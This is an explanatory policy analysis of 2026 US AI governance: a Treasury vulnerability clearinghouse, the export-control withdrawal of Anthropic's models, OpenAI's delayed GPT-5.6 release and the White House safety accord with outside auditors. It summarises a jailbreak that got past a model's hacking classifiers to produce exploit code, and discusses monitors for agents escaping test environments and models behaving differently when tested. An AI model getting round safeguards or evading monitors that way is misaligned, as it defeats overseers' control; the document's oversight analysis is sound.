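Speed matters because hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security company Mandiant said patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to prevent. This figure comes from Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), which interviewed specialists a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

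Norwell could also skip the first half of the process by writing directly to Parcel's developers, as most people who find flaws are likely to do. Private groups have set up their own coordination projects, including one run by the Linux Foundation. The specialists thought the government would be more useful at the end of the process, telling organisations which patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a competing project, called this "a really important role for the government".

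### Why officials chose the Treasury

When a House committee asked why CISA was not in charge, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved "financial gain". Banks are an obvious target for thieves, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Bessent told the Senate that banks had "the strongest cybersecurity departments" and that other industries could learn from them. But Mullin's argument does not cover foreign governments' hacking for espionage and sabotage, and the Treasury has no special knowledge of how to protect a water plant.

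The Treasury's ability to bring people together is a better reason for its involvement. Few officials could have gathered five of the country's most important bankers on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* quotes a source who said companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent "as a sober actor". His concerns about Mythos also persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to help reopen communication with Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

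This influence is more Bessent's than his department's. Axios reports that he clashed with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. In August a Republican senator, Jim Banks, sent Bessent questions about oversight of unreleased models, although Bessent did not oversee model testing. On 20 September Bessent led talks with China's vice-premier, where the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI safety problems.

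Five days later Trump ruled out making Bessent "AI czar", saying he was doing too good a job at the Treasury (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). In early October Trump announced an AI task force that included Bessent, but chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Under a successor less interested in AI, the Treasury's role could shrink to little more than the clearinghouse.

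CISA's weakness also helps explain the choice. The administration had cut the agency's staff, ended one of its main arrangements for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should rebuild CISA instead of recreating its work elsewhere. The Treasury may have been the more practical choice in June, when the order allowed only 30 days, but that doesn't make it a good permanent one, since the government could reverse its cuts to CISA.

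### Expertise, authority and trust

Moussouris argued that coordinating repairs depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have built over decades with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team. She said the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". CISA and Carnegie Mellon still do much of the technical work, which limits the damage. The Treasury's lack of expertise is a bigger problem in the testing framework, where officials had to decide how to measure a model's hacking ability.

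The Treasury's legal authority is also unclear. Mullin said that Bessent had "separate authority" but did not identify it, and the White House (2026) said only that Gold Eagle used the government's "existing authorities". Stamos pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of warning the public about flaws. The Treasury needs little power while companies take part willingly, but it could not make a software maker repair a dangerous flaw.

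The clearinghouse also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it again. A senior official told reporters in July that the clearinghouse effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

Banks have a particular reason to be cautious about reporting flaws in their own systems, because regulators, or customers who later sue, may use the reports as evidence against them. A lawyer raised this risk in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Bankers answer the Treasury's invitations because it is close to bank regulators, but that closeness may also make them less frank.

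The April briefing created a similar problem. If hackers break into one of the five banks, its shareholders could argue that the directors ignored a warning from the Treasury secretary, and nobody would have a record of what he said. Notice & Comment proposes that officials give each bank a confidential written summary after such a meeting, and that the bank's board record its response.

Critics could also object that the April meeting favoured one industry. Hospitals and power companies use much of the same vulnerable software, but their executives were not at the meeting. The order partly corrects this by providing for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse also includes the water industry, which suggests that it is not only for banks.

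A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to hackers, so the Treasury's own security matters. In November, its financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The bureau is separate from the clearinghouse, which keeps its cases on Carnegie Mellon's platform, but the breach won't reassure companies deciding whether to share their secrets.

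### Supervising AI companies like banks

The Treasury's involvement has drawn attention to the more ambitious idea that governments should supervise AI developers as they supervise banks. Regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The examiners read internal documents, question staff and tell managers what to fix. Their findings are confidential, which encourages banks to be open and avoids frightening depositors. If a bank does not fix a serious problem, its regulator can restrict its business.

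*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that working on site matters less than wide access to information, constant monitoring and detailed knowledge of each company. In autumn 2026, some developers began to admit outside evaluators on similar terms, but by voluntary agreement.

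An important advantage of continuous supervision for frontier AI is that it would cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An examiner who followed OpenAI's work all year could have asked about the irregular activity the company detected in May. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could afford a team for each. But examiners might still have missed the attack, since OpenAI itself took days to trace it.

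Keeping findings confidential would transfer less well from bank supervision to AI. It might make companies more candid. But investors can judge large banks without seeing the examiners' reports because the banks publish audited accounts. The public has much less information about AI models, and confidential examinations would add to the secrecy that already surrounds the testing framework.

There is also no agreed measure of how close an AI model is to causing a disaster. For a bank, regulators can use capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts can lose $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Regulators can set a minimum level of capital and calculate whether the bank would stay above it in a recession. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) tries to adapt for AI the buffers and stress tests that regulators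 introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, but presents its design as a proposal for governments and companies to test and improve.

Bank examiners also have legal power. A bank needs a charter to open and usually needs deposit insurance to attract customers, whereas an AI company needs neither. Bank regulators can influence AI developers mainly through the banks that buy their products. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were asking whether banks held their AI suppliers to adequate security standards and could disconnect from a hacked supplier. The examiners were using general rules, and new guidance in April on the risks of banks' models excluded generative AI and AI agents, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026).

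Supervision sometimes fails even with these powers. Examiners had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough. The government was able to protect the bank's depositors afterwards, but it could not retrieve a dangerous AI model once thieves had copied it.

In July, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and must obey (Claims Journal, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, supervises FINRA and would also supervise the new body. The plan was meant to satisfy banks worried about hacking and AI companies frustrated by unpredictable government decisions.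 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier.

An industry-funded body could pay for the expertise that the Treasury lacks. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He proposes that the body's examiners check how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release, and that even models for internal use be required to pass safety tests. A company could appeal a ruling to the body's board, then to a government supervisor, then to a federal court.

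The danger is that companies would write lenient rules for themselves. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let the government supervisor impose a rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one. He would not choose the Treasury or the SEC as that supervisor because neither has the technical background. Instead, he would build a new one around CAISI's model testers. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory.

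## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new models at the government's request.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI had helped test those safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models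 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved Fable's release.

Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei refused.

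At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from both models. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

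OpenAI's delay began while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, The Information reported. Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

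OpenAI had reluctantly agreed to the delay. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies and people defending networks. The company called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

### The danger the government cited

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It applied "until further notice" and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not explain how the models would help them. Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

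The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the software flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It later reported that three other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If those results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from Chinese hackers.

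Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no analysis that contradicts it. Officials may have feared that the technique would also unlock Fable's more dangerous abilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI does that kind of assessment. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

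An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That reason would apply to any model as good at hacking as Fable, even if no one had found a jailbreak.

### Why Americans lost access too

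The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Checking users' accounts would not have been enough to enforce the rule, because many businesses build models into their own software. A request may therefore come from a coding tool or an automated agent rather than a person logged in to Claude. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model indirectly. For example, an American bank with one Canadian programmer might break the rule without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

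Transformer argues that officials knew this and wanted to remove Fable for everyone. Sacks's account supports that reading, since he described a request to fix or remove the model, not to exclude foreigners. Export law let the government enforce the request quickly.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China.

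Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model's weights fit this rule best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Controls on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but let ordinary users keep using the model.

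The department had previously treated remote use of software as outside its powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions that took this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

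The government could reply that access may eventually give foreign developers some of the technology, because they can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that export rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue, a possibility Rozenshtein raises, that an answer containing information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool is itself controlled technology. This argument is stronger, but it would justify blocking particular answers, and the letter covered both models entirely.

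The worldwide scope is also hard to defend. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the order to British hospitals and Canadian lawyers as well. The other provision lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

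No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment period normally required for a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Speed and secrecy make sense in those cases, because a public warning would give the customer time to stock up. They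 made less sense for Fable, because millions of people noticed its withdrawal.

Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve these letters. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

A company that objects has few options, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Under the export regulations, a company can appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but in this case that was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. The export control statute also exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they judged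 the evidence badly.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics with very different politics reached similar conclusions about these events. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials had applied no agreed test or threshold. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asked whether the government now had a kill switch over American labs that it could use whenever someone reported a vulnerability. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both described approval as compulsory in practice. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" in a post quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

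Sacks had warned of this outcome in May, when he reportedly told Trump that the industry feared a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Seventeen days before Lutnick's letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) replied in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that having no settled process was more dangerous, because a government under pressure would then overreach.

The administration denies that it licenses model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's clause against licensing.

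That answer is accurate about the law but not about what happened. OpenAI told customers that the government had to clear them before they could use the preview, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government's withheld messages to AI labs about cleared partners begin on 25 June, the day before the preview. Officials therefore had at least some control over who could use it.

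### What refusal would have cost

OpenAI could legally have released the GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June instead of previewing them to 20 companies. The most obvious risk was receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. A company that keeps its model available to foreigners after receiving such a letter commits an offence. The export control statute allows fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

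OpenAI might have won in court, given the doubts about remote access, but few boards would choose to fight in those circumstances. A lawsuit can take months, and a frontier model can lose its lead in that time. OpenAI cooperated, which delayed its release by 13 days, while Anthropic lost Fable for almost three weeks after it resisted. At the time, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion.

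Kessler later came close to making the threat explicit when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A company that declines to take part therefore risks losing its market, so the framework is voluntary only in a very limited sense.

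"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the two leading developers that summer, although a normal licensing system would have been more predictable. An applicant for a drug licence knows which products need approval, what evidence to submit and who will decide. OpenAI could not be sure of any of this in June, while officials were still writing the framework.

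Government approval was also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Officials had vetted the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, but Sol was also one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Many people suspected that the June order was a punishment, because the administration had already tried to punish Anthropic that year. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the earlier dispute.

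Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

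On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

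Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and denied the company due process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told it they were "very close", which Lin found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

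However, on 25 September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a second statute, which Anthropic had challenged separately. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

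The Pentagon also has a serious argument about dependence on a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty could justify ending the contract, but it does not explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

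The dispute makes retaliation in June plausible but does not prove it. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Lutnick withdrew the order within three weeks, both of which count against retaliation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the delay of GPT-5.6 as the answer to whether officials were singling Anthropic out. The delay shows that OpenAI was not exempt, but not why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. The reason may be that OpenAI agreed when asked, or that officials disliked Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the letter was secret and gave no detailed reasons.

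Even rare favouritism would do harm, because a company that expects officials to hold its criticism against it has a reason to keep quiet about safety problems, including the government's own. Anthropic made a related argument when it asked for the rehearing. It said the appeals ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

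### The case for an emergency power

Some releases could be dangerous enough that a government should be able to act without waiting for a new law or a long hearing. If a public model could reliably break into the computer systems of hospitals or power stations, more people would be harmed each day it stayed available. Its developer might disagree about the danger, or agree but still hesitate to lose the revenue. An emergency order can work well against a hosted model because the developer can switch it off within hours, but it would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

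Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated the point in its statement on 12 June, but said that the power should come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had also encouraged officials to take the risk seriously by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

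Supporters of executive discretion add that judges are badly placed to second-guess urgent security decisions. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. In doing so, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

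Withdrawing Fable and Mythos harmed more than Anthropic. Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that such controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. European customers lost the models whatever the motive, though *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cautions against treating the order as a deliberate weapon against Europe.

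Preventing a disaster would justify these harms, but the public evidence for the June order falls well short of showing that one was likely. It consists of a jailbreak that Anthropic says exposed no capabilities that weaker models lack. Officials can misuse the power to block releases even if it is necessary, so much of the debate since June has been about how to limit it. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would put such a power into law.

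### Limits on the power

With published criteria, companies would know in advance what could trigger an order. Just Security asked the Commerce Department to explain what the threat is, what a developer must do to end the restrictions, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use an existing temporary category on the export control list to publish technical thresholds for all developers.

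Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. But AI companies benefit from low scores, so government testers would need to score jailbreaks themselves.

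A time limit would make officials review the evidence again. The June letter had no end date, and when Lutnick relaxed the controls he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". If the order had expired after two weeks, he would have had to justify renewing it on 26 June, by which time Anthropic and the government had examined the jailbreak together. The Center for American Progress has proposed that any presidential power to restrict models be temporary.

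People on both sides of the Pentagon dispute support court review. Thayer, who disagrees with Lin's ruling, accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But court review can be too slow. Lin's final judgment came six months after Trump's ban, and the controls on Fable ended only a week after Legion sued over them. A useful right of appeal would require a hearing within days, probably with some evidence heard in closed session.

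Graduated steps would let the government respond to a small problem without removing a model. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the country lacks both a trusted way to evaluate security risks and proportionate remedies for them. Judging by the June events, officials might first order a developer to block a reported technique by a deadline, then to send all hacking-related requests to a weaker model, then to restrict the model to vetted customers. Anthropic and the government arrived at versions of all three within weeks, but only after the models had gone offline. Under such a scheme, Amodei would have received a formal order with stated reasons instead of the request he refused, and he could have contested the order while Fable stayed available to most of its users.

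## The White House accord of September 2026 and its outside auditors

In summer 2026 the Trump administration forced one developer to withdraw its models and pressed another to delay a release. It returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of safety commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign the accord.

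*AISN #83* explains that "superintelligence", the word used in the accord's name, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The word usually means machines that far surpass human beings, which are not the accord's subject. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term too.

### Four layers

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

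1. **Controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
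3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer includes training, so the accord covers internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The government's secret testing framework probably does not cover such tests.

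The fourth layer addresses a weakness that the same attack exposed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about security months before the attack. An internal team can do little if managers disregard it and nobody else finds out. Under the accord, the team's warnings would also reach the board. But directors differ in how far they can resist a chief executive. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

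The accord contains no penalties, names no enforcer and gives nobody the power to stop a release. An auditor who finds that the controls are failing can tell the board committee, which can press managers to repair them, but the company can release the model in the meantime without breaking any rule. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. The commission is probably the existing agency best placed to punish a company that advertises an audit it never had.

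### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for its technical safety controls.
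- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so an intelligence official now leads the government's side of the accord. So far he has only agreed on dates with the companies. The auditors will work for the companies, not for him.

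The companies will also write the standards. In September they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the January deadline concerns each company's internal rules. The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit had the same weakness, because companies chose their own thresholds and often described them vaguely. If a standard is weak, an audit confirming that a company follows it may not make anyone safer.

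The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee that meets in January may therefore review compliance without a completed audit. Hiring auditors early would be useful if they could object to a poor standard before a company adopted it, but the accord does not give them that job.

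The accord's audits go only to the board committee. A company may share the results more widely, but it has not promised to show them to the government, its competitors or the public.

### Whether a company can choose an independent auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. In *Schellman CEO*, published in November, Desai (2026) criticized a gap in the accord, described in the headline as a "giant loophole", and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. But the conflict of interest she raises is well known from other industries.

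The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

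The accord lets the company choose its auditor and does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work. A model's safety is also harder to check than a chimney's smoke, which a second inspector can measure again. There is no agreed way to measure a model's safety and no legal limit to compare the result with.

American accounting rules offer a partial remedy. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by forbidding auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a public board to inspect auditing firms. The accord adopts the committee of independent directors but has no counterpart to the inspection board.

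Even an honest auditor can give only limited assurance that a safeguard works. Suppose a monitoring program is meant to alert staff whenever an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The auditor stages 50 escape attempts, and the program catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 6%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the program misses no more than 6% of attempts like these. Among 10,000 real attempts, a 6% miss rate would let 600 through. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the auditor would need to stage about 3,000 attempts without a miss. The calculation also assumes that real escapes resemble the staged ones, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

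### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, one of the signatories, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, though METR has no legal powers and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and has taken investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

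| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within an agreed scope | Whatever the company arranges |
| What they can publish | Their reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their findings, independently | No promise of publication |
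| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay | Everything, unless it agrees otherwise |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. METR's terms are therefore not standard at Anthropic, let alone across the industry.

The evaluator's right to publish does much to offset the company's freedom to choose its evaluator. A company can pick someone friendly, but outsiders can judge whether a published report is too lenient. Publication also gives the evaluator a reputation to protect. An auditor who reports only to the board risks less by being lenient, since few people will read the report.

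Limits on what auditors may examine can matter as much as limits on what they may publish. METR and Redwood Research could publish what they found about the Hugging Face attack, but they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's new assessors also work within agreed scopes, so the value of their reports will depend on what those scopes exclude.

There are few qualified evaluators. METR is involved in both arrangements and took part in the summer's main investigation, and four other companies have until the end of December to find an auditor. An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them, but it may worry that a harsh report on one will make the others less willing to give it access.

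### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

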